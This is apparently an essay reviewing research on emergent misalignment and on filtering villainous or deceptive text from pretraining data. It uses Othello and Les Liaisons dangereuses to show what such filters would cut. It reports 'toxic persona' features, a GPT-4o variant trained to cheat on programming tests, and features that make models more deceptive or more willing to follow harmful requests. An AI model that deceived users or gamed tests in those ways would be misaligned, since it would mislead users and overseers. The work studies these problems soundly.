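They named the most powerful of the ten the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed much of the harmful behavior in the fine-tuned models. Among the models they compared, the rise in this feature separated every misaligned model from every well-behaved one. Strengthening and weakening the feature shows that it affects behavior and doesn't merely accompany it, but can't show which text the model learned it from.

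### Passages that activate the toxic persona

The toxic persona feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In one passage that OpenAI prints, two German airmen of the Second World War laugh about firing on a crowd in an English market square. In a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, a woman plots to trap Harry into marriage. In another story, a man boasts that he has a system for seducing any woman he meets, and his friend cringes.

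All three passages are depictions. The airmen were real, but the transcript's publisher warned that it made "disturbing, often harrowing reading". Removing text by cruel or dishonest authors would probably leave all three in the corpus.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. One is most active on long stretches of deliberately terrible advice, such as a mock guide for executives who want a hostile workplace. The guide is clearly an attack on such executives, yet strengthening this feature also made GPT-4o misaligned. A filter aimed only at villains would therefore miss some of the text that activates the relevant features.

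In a smaller experiment more directly related to deception, the same paper by Wang and colleagues examines a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to cheat on programming tests. They found a feature that is highly active on text in which one character lies to another. Strengthening this feature in ordinary GPT-4o made the model more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tool it needed to find the answer. So a feature that is active on depictions of lying can also make a model more deceptive.

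A feature's strong response to such depictions doesn't show that the model learned to deceive from them. Wang and colleagues also read passages from a public web collection rather than the text they had used to train the autoencoder. OpenAI hedges on this point, writing that the model has a misaligned persona "presumably as a result of training on diverse internet text".

### One million web documents

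Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to get further in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by searching a pretraining corpus and then training models on what they found. They used four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice written by an AI model.

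The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and another model scored the 240 answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. After harmful fine-tuning, 16.67% to 35% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects.

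They then compared features much as OpenAI had. Most of the features that changed had nothing obvious to do with harm. Among the rest, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to talk a model out of its rules became more active. Of the 126 candidates they selected across the four models, 25 caused misalignment when strengthened. The feature with the strongest effect, in Gemma 3, is active on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 62.08% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers tried it.

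Three of the four effective features in Llama match ones that Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen had already reported in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, although the two teams selected features differently.

Vetter and colleagues took one million web documents, divided evenly among 24 topics, from the open corpus used to train OLMo-3. For each of 23 harmful features, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activity and inspected the top 1,000. Some were stories or fan pages about villains. Others concerned domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts by victims of abuse and reports of vigilantes who described their violence as self-defense. The sarcasm features were most active on mocking blog posts about many subjects, and for some features no topic supplied more than a tenth of the top documents.

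The ranking gives a rough idea of how easily such text could be separated from the rest. Average activity fell by a factor of 3 to 15 between the top 1,000 documents and the top 30,000. If it kept falling at the same rate, as a power of rank, through the whole million, removing the top 5% of documents would remove 13% to 54% of total activity, depending on the feature. Those figures fall between the results for the two invented corpora described earlier, where the same cut removed 90% of the conduct in one and 8% in the other. The extrapolation could easily be wrong, since a feature may be inactive on most documents, in which case the cut would remove a larger share of its activity. The ranking also measures activity in a model, and a victim's account of abuse can score as high as a page that recommends abuse.

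### Training on the documents

If these documents teach a model to behave badly, training on them might bring the behavior out. For three of the features, Vetter and colleagues filtered the 50,000 highest-ranked documents down to 1,000, favoring readable text that seemed to normalize harm. An AI model then wrote a question to go with each document, so that the document could serve as the answer. The researchers made two versions of this data. In the first, GPT-4o-mini tidied up the human text while keeping its content and tone. In the second, it used each document only as a starting point for a new question and answer on the same theme. They repeated both procedures with randomly chosen documents.

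| Text used to fine-tune Gemma 3 | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice written by an AI model | 35.00% | 5.42% |
| New pairs based on top-ranked documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| New pairs based on random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% |
| Top-ranked human documents, tidied up | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Random human documents, tidied up | 1.67% | 37.08% |

The human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment in any of the three models tested. The highest rate they produced was the 4.58% in the table, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. The newly written pairs were much more effective at causing misalignment, even when the researchers trained one model on pairs based on another model's feature.

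The subject matter had some effect. Across the comparable runs combined, 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on pairs based on top-ranked documents, against 2.3% for pairs based on random ones. But the counts are small. Gemma 3's 10.42% is 25 answers out of 240, all from one fine-tuned model answering the same eight questions. Domingues and colleagues warn that with so few questions, the measured rate depends heavily on which ones are chosen. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which harms they showed, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model lies more.

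Vetter and colleagues suggest that the new pairs may have worked where the human text failed because of their question-and-answer format, the phrasing of AI-written text, or both. The format alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because the tidied documents also had questions attached. But a blog post with an invented question in front of it may still not read like something an assistant would say. A newly written pair shows the assistant giving a harmful answer, which is closer to enactment than to a story about somebody else.

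The human text may instead have failed to make the models misaligned because it disrupted them too much for them to behave like coherent villains. A gentler run on 500 documents kept Gemma 3 coherent and produced only 0.83% misaligned answers, but perhaps it taught the model very little. The experiment is therefore evidence against the simple claim that reading about villains makes an assistant villainous, but it doesn't rule that claim out.

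Wang and colleagues had similar results with human-written code containing security flaws, wrong answers to mathematics problems and other poor material. When they stopped training before the model became too incoherent, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. But most of the writers had made mistakes rather than set out to hurt anyone, so these results are weaker evidence about malicious text.

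Some human writing seems to change how models behave. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four finished models on Twitter posts, then briefly retrained them to follow instructions. Training on short, popular posts raised Llama 3 8B's score on a psychopathy questionnaire from 2.2 to 75.7 out of 100, and a measure of its willingness to follow harmful requests from 61.4 to 88.8. But training on long posts that nobody had liked or shared also raised the psychopathy score, to 39.7. When the researchers chose posts for poor quality instead of popularity, the harm was generally smaller and less consistent. They had selected the popular posts without considering their content, so the study is evidence that human text can worsen a model's behavior, but not that depictions of cruelty caused the change.

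### A villain or a blur?

The toxic persona account fits the persona selection model because it assumes that fine-tuning moves the assistant toward a character the model has already learned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

Four models played 100 characters, including a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flowers, and answered 30 moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5. They answered each question ten times as each character. Ordinary GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers. That rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. The insecure training also made GPT-4o contradict itself more when playing the same character. Its ten answers to a question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two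 cases after the secure training.

Costa and Vicente also asked three ordinary models to play eight unpleasant characters, such as a corrupt gang enforcer and a vengeful prison guard. In these roles, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. The misaligned models, which were not given a character to play, kept their ratings for care and fairness high and tended to raise their ratings for loyalty, authority and purity. If fine-tuning had simply turned the assistant into this kind of villain, the two sets of ratings should have been more similar.

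This counts against the toxic persona account but doesn't refute it. Several of OpenAI's ten features concern sarcasm, yet none of the eight characters was a sarcastic joker. And a skilled manipulator might well claim to value fairness on a questionnaire. The blur account also has to explain why weakening a single feature can restore much of a model's good behavior. Costa and Vicente accept that both changes may happen together. Domingues and colleagues point out that the competing explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet compare them fairly.

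If part of the harm comes from blurred characters, filtering villains out of the corpus would remove only one cause. The assistant may also go wrong because its good features weaken. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning suppressed features for refusals, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant, and that strengthening one of these features in Llama cut misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67%. OpenAI's follow-up states a similar finding in its title, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. Removing villains from the corpus would not obviously strengthen those features.

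### Knowing a villain and acting like one

Text about villains could give a model the concept of a villain, which later training can attach to the assistant. It could also make the assistant more inclined to act like a villain even if later training goes well. The studies of features fit the first possibility better. Ordinary GPT-4o evidently has a toxic persona feature, yet it suggests freelance work to people who need money. Vetter and colleagues interpret their own results similarly, suggesting that the newly written pairs tie an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one.

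Repairing a misaligned model supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Its pretraining corpus hadn't changed, so the corpus can't be enough on its own to make the model misaligned, though it may still be necessary.

Vetter and colleagues say that their ranking is correlational. They don't know whether any of the four models trained on the documents they found, because the models' real training corpora are secret and they used an open corpus as a substitute. Adding or removing such documents during pretraining would test the link directly, but they lacked the computing resources to do this.

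A good test would be to train three models from scratch: one on the full corpus, one on the corpus without the documents that rank highest for villain features, and one on the corpus without the same amount of other text on the same topics. All three would then get identical post-training. If the villain text only teaches a model what villains are like, the model trained without it should be worse at recognizing or writing villains but no better behaved in ordinary use. If the text also makes a model inclined to act like a villain, the model trained without it should lie to, manipulate or threaten its users less often than the other two.

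The researchers should then fine-tune all three models on insecure code. Even if the villain text supplies only the concept, a model trained without that text might be harder to corrupt, and a developer could reasonably want that protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that filtering the pretraining text did not stop models from becoming emergently misaligned, which gives some reason to doubt that the protection would work.

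Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, ran a miniature version of such a test with a small model and an artificial language. Every task had two valid answers, and they simply labeled one of them "misaligned". They varied how often that answer appeared in pretraining, trained the model to prefer the other one, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to a single task in a single setting. More misaligned examples in pretraining made the misaligned behavior spread further on a hard task but had little effect on an easy one. But the model had seen the misaligned answers as answers to copy, so the experiment is closer to removing scam emails than to removing novels about swindlers.

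## Choosing what to cut and counting how much goes

To train a model without harmful text, a developer has to decide which text is harmful and how much of the text around it to remove. The developer can remove everything from a website or author, or only a document, a passage or a single token. Larger units take less work to judge because there are fewer of them, but removing them also removes more harmless text.

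### Websites and authors

The easiest filter to apply is a list of websites to leave out. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) give some idea of how well this might work. They examined OpenWebText, an imitation of the corpus that OpenAI used for its early model GPT-2, made up of about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored each page from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a Google tool that looks for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. They found that 2.1% of the pages scored at least 0.5.

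The researchers then matched pages from news sites with published reliability ratings for those sites. Less reliable sites tended to have a higher proportion of toxic pages, but the rank correlation was only −0.35, where −1 would mean that the more reliable of any two sites always had the lower proportion. Filtering out unreliable sites would therefore remove some toxic pages with little effort, but it would leave those on reputable sites and discard many pages that were inaccurate but not rude.

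At least 3% of the pages had been linked from forums that Reddit banned or quarantined, and these pages were more toxic than the rest. If they were ten times as likely to be toxic, dropping them would remove about 24% of the toxic pages and only 3% of the corpus, but most of the toxic pages would remain. OpenAI excluded some offensive forums when it collected GPT-2's corpus, and 4.3% of that corpus still counted as toxic.

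Dropping authors can look far more efficient. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) mentions a collection of hateful tweets in which 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones came from a single author. But the collection's creators had oversampled certain users, so these shares are weak evidence about Twitter as a whole. A classifier trained on the collection might learn to recognize one person's style instead of racism. Many web pages also have no named author.

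In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) checked ten corpora for toxic language. By one measure, two collections of scientific papers, which would seem safe to keep, had the highest rates. The table compares them with three collections of web pages.

| Corpus | Documents a classifier flagged | Documents with a listed offensive word | Offensive words per million tokens | Median length in tokens |
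|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2ORC (papers) | 10.5% | 16.6% | 136 | 4,538 |
| peS2o (papers) | 9.6% | 17.0% | 136 | 4,582 |
| OpenWebText | 16.5% | 13.8% | 477 | 634 |
| OSCAR (web) | 9.6% | 9.0% | 514 | 423 |
| C4 (web) | 5.8% | 0.01% | 1 | 227 |

In the first two columns of figures, a whole document counts if it contains even one flagged sentence or listed word. Papers are many times longer than web pages, so they have many more chances to contain one. But per token, papers have less than a third as many offensive words as OpenWebText or OSCAR. C4 has almost none because its makers had removed pages containing words on a blocklist, but the classifier still flagged 5.8% of what was left.

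How much of a corpus is counted as toxic depends as much on the counting rule as on the corpus. OpenWebText is 2.1% toxic when Perspective scores each page once, and 16.5% toxic when another classifier scores each sentence and a page counts as toxic if any of its sentences does.

Selecting well-written text would not remove the need to choose what to cut. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that quality filters leave most toxic text in place, and that the choice of filter also affects which people and groups lose mentions. Toxicity is also a poor proxy for deception, manipulation and cruelty, because these can be polite. In *Les Liaisons dangereuses*, for example, Valmont manipulates Madame de Tourvel through very polite letters.

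### Whole documents

Judging each page separately lets a developer keep the good pages of a bad site. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, built a classifier at Microsoft that tries to separate pages that discuss a harm from pages that promote it. They use three labels:

- A *safe* page has nothing to do with the harms they were looking for.
- A *topical* page discusses one of those harms, as a news report or an academic study might.
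- A *toxic* page promotes the harm or gives instructions for it.

Under illegal activity, for example, cybersecurity awareness material is classed as topical and a detailed guide to financial fraud as toxic. Topical pages mostly depict harm, while toxic pages mostly carry it out or encourage it. Presumably, the consumer guide to flooded cars would be topical and the forum post about shampooing the carpets would be toxic.

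Mendu and colleagues wrote a long prompt for GPT-4o explaining how to apply the labels, and tested it on web pages that two experts had labeled by hand. They then used it to label three million pages. A third came from Common Crawl, a huge web archive, and the rest from C4 and FineWeb, two corpora that other developers had made by cleaning such archives. Depending on the corpus, GPT-4o labeled between 2.1% and 4.1% of the pages toxic and between 3.4% and 10.6% topical.

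FineWeb had the most topical pages and Common Crawl the fewest. The researchers attribute this partly to the filters behind FineWeb and C4, which remove many shopping pages, leaving a larger share of news, health and law. Cleaning up a corpus can therefore make depictions of harm more common in it.

The researchers used about 250,000 of the labeled pages to train HarmFormer, a much smaller model that a developer could run over a whole corpus. Its precision for toxic pages was 0.88, so 88% of the pages it flagged really were toxic according to the test labels. Its recall was 0.81, so it found 81% of the toxic pages. It did much worse on some kinds of harm:

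| Kind of harm | Toxic pages in FineWeb | Topical pages in FineWeb | HarmFormer's precision | HarmFormer's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activity | 0.9% | 2.4% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
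| Any of these | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Most of the pages HarmFormer wrongly flagged were what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, which neutrally describe a hateful statement or a violent act. GPT-4o, which labeled HarmFormer's training data, also had trouble with these pages, so some of the errors were already in the labels.

One million FineWeb pages would include about 39,000 toxic pages and 106,000 topical ones. At the overall rates in the table, HarmFormer would catch about 31,600 of the toxic pages and miss 7,400. It would also cut about 4,300 pages that were not toxic. In total, it would remove roughly 36,000 pages, or 3.6% of the sample, a loss many developers would accept.

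If the developer also wanted to remove the depictions, even a perfect classifier would have to cut about 145,000 pages, or 14.5%. The number would be a little lower if some pages were toxic for one harm and topical for another. These are shares of pages rather than tokens, so the share of text lost could be larger or smaller.

The results are worse for hate and violence, the category closest to cruelty. The million pages would contain about 3,000 toxic pages, which promote hate or violence, and 35,000 topical ones, which report on or discuss it. HarmFormer would catch about 1,300 of the toxic pages, miss 1,700 and wrongly cut 900 others. Removing the topical pages as well would mean cutting nearly twelve of them for every toxic page.

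Those topical pages may also elicit less bad behavior. Mendu and colleagues gave six base models the openings of passages from their web pages, each cut off where a toxic continuation was most likely. The models continued 76% of the toxic openings with toxic text, but only 12% of the safe and topical ones. This shows that a model's output depends on its prompt, but not how the model would have behaved if it had never been trained on the topical pages.

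### Precision on the real web

HarmFormer's precision would probably be lower on a real corpus, because Mendu and colleagues left out most of the safe pages when they built their training and test sets. Any classifier wrongly flags some harmless pages, and harmless pages make up a much larger share of the real web than of those sets.

Suppose 30% of the test pages were toxic. Out of 10,000 test pages, HarmFormer would correctly flag 2,430. A precision of 0.88 would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 330 of the 7,000 others, or 4.7%. If it made the same mistake with 4.7% of the 961,000 pages in the FineWeb sample that are not toxic, it would wrongly cut about 45,500 pages instead of 4,300:

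precision = 31,600 / (31,600 + 45,500) ≈ 0.41

More than half of what it removed would then be text the developer meant to keep. The 30% figure is invented, and the real fall could be smaller. If nearly all of HarmFormer's mistakes are topical pages, leaving out safe pages would have made little difference to its precision.

The test also measured agreement with GPT-4o, so HarmFormer's recall of 0.44 means that it found 44% of the pages GPT-4o flagged. GPT-4o misses toxic pages too. When prompted to judge pages that experts had labeled, it found only 61% of the toxic ones about hate and violence.

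None of the five categories covers ordinary lying, which is a larger problem for anyone worried about deception. A fraud manual counts as illegal activity and a false health claim as ideological harm, but a man's post about how he hides his affair from his wife would probably be classed as safe, as would advice on using silence to make a friend feel guilty. A count that included everyday deceit and emotional manipulation would be higher than 3.9% for toxic pages and 10.6% for topical ones.

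Unlike most other harms, deception looks harmless when it is done well. A filter that reads one page at a time is likely to keep a dealer's advertisement for a flood-damaged car and cut the news story that exposes him. Likewise, it might keep Valmont's love letter in *Dangerous Liaisons* and cut his confession. However, a classifier can learn to catch scams that use familiar wording.

### Quoting a lie and telling one

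HarmFormer's trouble with reporting pages is common among classifiers. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, for example by quoting someone else. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models could make this distinction. They paired hateful or false statements with replies that repeated some of their words to reject the statements. In one pair, a post calls a vaccine "experimental gene therapy", and the reply repeats the phrase and explains why it is wrong.

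GPT-4 treated the quotation as the replier's own claim in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When the researchers asked it whether the replies were themselves hateful or misinforming, it wrongly flagged 9% and 10%, respectively. It flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken the quotation for a claim, compared with 4.5% of the others. Explaining the difference between quoting a claim and making it in the prompt reduced these errors.

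A filter that wrongly cut 9% of FineWeb's topical pages would remove about 9,500 harmless pages from the sample of one million. If its recall matched HarmFormer's, its precision would be about 0.77. These figures are only a rough guide, because the replies were short and unusually hard to classify, and GPT-4 is an old model.

Commercial services have similar problems. Hartmann and colleagues audited five services that websites use to screen comments, including ones from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. In the sample they read of texts wrongly flagged as hateful, plain descriptions made up 9% to 35%, depending on the service, and replies opposing hate speech made up another 6% to 9%.

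A developer can write the exemption into the rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper about a safety classifier, gives example rules that list journalism about crime, violence in thrillers, replies that document abuse and lessons in spotting scams as harmless. This should help, but classifiers don't always follow such rules. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested a rule under which text was unsafe only if it gave usable details of a harmful procedure. Some models still blocked requests that only mentioned such a procedure.

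### Why novels fail the test

Even an accurate classifier will condemn most long works if one bad passage is enough. Suppose that 2% of all 300-word passages show deception, manipulation or cruelty, and that whether one passage does is independent of the others. The 2% is invented. The chance that a document of *n* passages contains none of this conduct is

0.98ⁿ

An article of two passages has a 96% chance of being clean, while a novel of 300 passages, or 90,000 words, has about a 0.2% chance. Half of documents with about 34 passages fail. That is roughly 10,000 words, the length of a longish short story.

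Suppose a corpus consists of 15,000 of these articles and 100 of these novels, so that each group has nine million words. Dropping every document with a bad passage would remove about 600 articles and, very probably, all 100 novels. The developer would lose 52% of the words to remove passages that make up 2% of them.

Passages in the same work are not independent. Cruelty clusters in war memoirs and is rare in cookbooks, so more long works would survive than this calculation suggests. But classifier errors would remove some of them. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, a novel with nothing objectionable in it has only a 5% chance of surviving.

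The developer could instead drop a document only if more than a tenth of its passages are bad. This rule would keep nearly every novel in the example, because an average novel has six bad passages out of 300. But it would also keep those bad passages, and it would still drop an article with one bad passage out of two.

HarmFormer avoids the problem less satisfactorily, by reading only the first 1,024 tokens of a document. In an edition of *Les Liaisons dangereuses* that includes Laclos's two mock prefaces, it would stop before reaching the novel's first letter.

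### Cutting *Othello*

Removing only some passages from a book seems like a sensible compromise, and some developers already do this. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes how researchers prepared 150 books to train a model that writes fiction. They split the books into passages of 500 to 800 tokens and ran an automatic toxicity screen on the passages from BookCorpus, a collection of novels. They exempted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books that are out of copyright.

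Violence is fairly easy to find in passages of this size, because a killing usually takes only a few sentences to describe. *Automating Violence Detection and Categorization from Ancient Texts* (2025) describes models trained to recognize violent passages in Plutarch's biographies, using a database in which those passages were already marked. In the test set, 129 of 500 passages were violent, but the researchers put that set together themselves, so the figure doesn't show how much of Plutarch is violent.

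A deception can run through a whole work. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago is angry that his general, Othello, has promoted Cassio over him. He persuades Othello that Cassio is sleeping with Othello's wife, Desdemona. Othello smothers her, learns the truth and kills himself.

A developer who started by cutting the coarse language from *Othello* would leave Iago's plot intact, because Iago does most of his damage politely. The play would lose little without lines like the one in the first scene, where Iago shouts to Desdemona's father that an old black ram is "tupping your white ewe". But when Iago first sets out to make Othello jealous, he watches Cassio leave Desdemona and mutters that he doesn't like it. Othello asks what he said, and Iago replies, "Nothing, my lord." Soon afterward he warns Othello to beware of jealousy, which, read alone, is good advice from a loyal friend.

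Existing filters also have trouble detecting harm in mild language. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in a set of long, explicit comments, but 75% in a set where the hate was mainly implied.

Next, the developer might cut everything Iago says. He has the longest part, about a third of the play, and without it Othello would answer questions missing from the text and murder his wife for no apparent reason. The remaining text would still contain plenty of deception. Othello repeats Iago's accusations as if they were facts. Iago's wife, Emilia, gives him a handkerchief that Desdemona dropped, then tells Desdemona she doesn't know where it is. Desdemona tells Othello that the handkerchief is not lost, and as she dies she tries to protect him by claiming that she killed herself.

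To remove all of this, the developer would have to cut most of the plot. The remaining story would be about a general who marries in secret and sails to Cyprus to fight the Turks, but a storm scatters their fleet before he arrives.

Thomas Bowdler, whose name gave English the word "bowdlerize", removed little from Shakespeare's plays in his *Family Shakspeare* of 1818 beyond language he thought nobody should read aloud to a family. In the original *Othello*, Iago says that Desdemona and Othello are making "the beast with two backs". In Bowdler's version, Iago says only that they are "together", but his plot and the murder remain.

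Bowdler knew that cutting passages had not made the play suitable. He conceded in his introduction that its subject was a poor fit for family reading, and advised anyone who still objected to move the play from the parlor to a private room, which meant removing the whole document from the family's shared books.

### Single tokens

The smallest unit is the token. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to know whether removing tokens could keep a model from learning a dangerous subject. Their models were too small to learn anything dangerous, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They worked in four steps:

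1. They took a sparse autoencoder for an existing model and had AI models describe its features and pick out the medical ones. About 600 features remained.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the mark to neighboring tokens on which any of the features was active, so as to catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".
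3. They trained a small classifier to reproduce the marks. It reads the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" can refer to a disease or to a computer program.
4. They ran the classifier over a collection of educational web pages and trained new models on the result. Some models could read the medical tokens but got no practice at predicting them. For others, a placeholder replaced the medical tokens altogether.

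Replacing medical tokens with placeholders worked best. The largest model trained this way was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford dropped whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

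The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, at least up to the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. The effect of filtering was also fairly hard to undo. Restoring the lost medical knowledge took about 13 times as much medical text as restoring it in a model that had learned medicine normally and then had it erased.

Removing tokens worked better than dropping documents, even though the token classifier was less accurate at its task than the document classifier was at its own. On a score that combines precision and recall, the token classifier got 0.89 and the document classifier got 0.94. But a document filter can't remove part of a page. An article about the war in Syria may contain a paragraph about a disease that sand flies spread, and the filter must either drop the whole article or keep the paragraph. Models can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2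 did when it picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

Token filtering depends on marking the right tokens. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by marking far more tokens and training a larger model, but this made the model worse at everything else.

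They suggest that the method would probably work on text that makes a model more likely to misbehave, such as stories about AI systems that turn on people. But they tested it only on medicine, which has a large vocabulary of its own. A model trained without medical tokens will rarely have come across "catheter". They point out that toxic writing is different, because a model that has never seen a toxic passage will still have seen most of the same words in harmless ones. The consumer guide to flooded cars has both good and bad uses, and they also concede that filtering is hard to get right for information of that kind.

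Deceit has even fewer distinctive words. Desdemona's "It is not lost" is four common words, a lie only because she has already looked for the handkerchief and failed to find it. In *Othello* the evidence comes shortly before the lie, but in a novel it may come ten chapters earlier, or in a detective story ten chapters later. Current models can read a whole book at once, so a developer could have one find the lies, though this would cost much more than running a small classifier. Somebody would still have to decide whether each lie includes only the false sentence or also the plan behind it and everything the victim says while believing it.

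Replacing only the false sentence with a placeholder would leave strong clues to what it said. If Desdemona's "It is not lost" were replaced, the text would still include Othello asking for the handkerchief before it and demanding "Fetch't, let me see't" straight afterward. This is less of a problem for a medical phrase, because the filter also removes many of the other medical words that tend to surround it.

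## What knowledge and skill would leave with the text

A developer who removed *Othello* to keep a model from learning Iago's methods would also remove a detailed account of how a sensible man comes to believe a lie. Researchers have measured some of the losses from cutting such text, mostly in small models. Other losses are inferred by argument and have not been measured, including those that would probably matter most to somebody asking an assistant for help.

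### A model without novels

The most direct measurement concerns fiction. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT, a model that Google developed in 2018. BERT guesses a hidden word from the words on both sides, rather than continuing a text as an assistant does. One version was trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, a website for self-published books.

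Roland and So first tested both versions on Wikipedia articles that neither had been trained on. The Wikipedia-only model correctly predicted 65% of the hidden words and the model with fiction 63%, as expected, since the first had been trained on a third more Wikipedia text. But the model with fiction did consistently better on about two dozen words, including many pronouns, such as "you", "she" and "them", and words such as "know", "want", "asks", "could" and "something". It did worse on names such as "Michelle" and "Ronnie".

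A name in an encyclopedia usually refers to somebody in the outside world, but "she" refers to somebody the text has already introduced, so a model has to keep track of people across sentences to predict it. Roland and So conclude that fiction improved this skill, and that the model also learned how characters address each other and reason aloud about what might be true. When they had each model generate fifty sentences, the Wikipedia-only model produced statements about elections and hockey semi-finals. About half of the sentences from the model whose training included fiction contained dialogue, and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions.

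The gap was much larger for novels that were in neither model's training data. The model trained with fiction correctly predicted 66% of the hidden words, and the Wikipedia-only model 54%. The average gain was 1.03 bits per word, which means the model trained with fiction typically gave the correct word about twice the probability that the other model did.

Roland and So then looked for the passages where fiction had helped most, taking one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and most came at a turning point in the story. In a scene from a romance novel, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and infers that he wants to argue with her. Roland and So say that the model learned from such scenes to present characters as people with intentions that other characters work out from their faces and words. Merteuil uses this skill to deceive people,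 and Tourvel needed it to see through Valmont.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a current model. BERT is tiny by today's standards, and current models train on thousands of times as much text. A larger model might learn the same things from far less fiction, or learn subtler things from novels than BERT could. The comparison was also with Wikipedia, which rarely addresses anyone as "you", whereas large corpora are full of forum threads, interviews and letters that do so constantly. The experiment shows that novels add something to Wikipedia, but not that a corpus full of conversation would lose anything without them.

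In a bigger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter Norwegian model, then continued its training separately on several collections from publishers. Newspapers raised its average test score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, but fiction lowered it by 1.40%, so a developer going by these scores would have reason to drop the novels.

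The 28 tasks behind the scores included translation, summarization and comma placement. None tested whether a model could follow a plot or write a story, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests that do. Training on fiction did make the model's writing more varied. The collection of novels was smaller than the newspaper or nonfiction book collections, but each run had the same number of training steps. The model therefore probably went through the novels more times, which may explain part of the drop in scores.

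*Alignment Pretraining* used a deliberately broad keyword filter to remove text about AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which was replaced with other documents, and the resulting models did about as well as the others on tests of general ability. This suggests that cutting a lot of text need not make a model less capable overall. But if the benchmarks don't test what the missing text taught, the scores won't show whether the model has lost it.

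### Keeping track of who knows what

To understand a lie, a reader has to follow what each person believes. Psychologists test a simple version of this skill with stories about false beliefs. In one, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. When David comes back for the wine, a reader with this skill will expect him to look in the garage.

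*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages of this kind. In half of them, the character saw the object move and so had a true belief. Only 14 models reliably took account of what the character had seen. The best scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. These models were fairly small, and *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) cites earlier research in which large commercial models did as well as adults.

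The skill seems to require a lot of text. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested two families of models at different points in training. Pythia models, which were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. Only the two larger of the three OLMo 2 models improved, and they did so late in pretraining. A filter that cut a few percent of a huge corpus would hardly change the amount of text, so any damage would have to come from losing the most useful examples.

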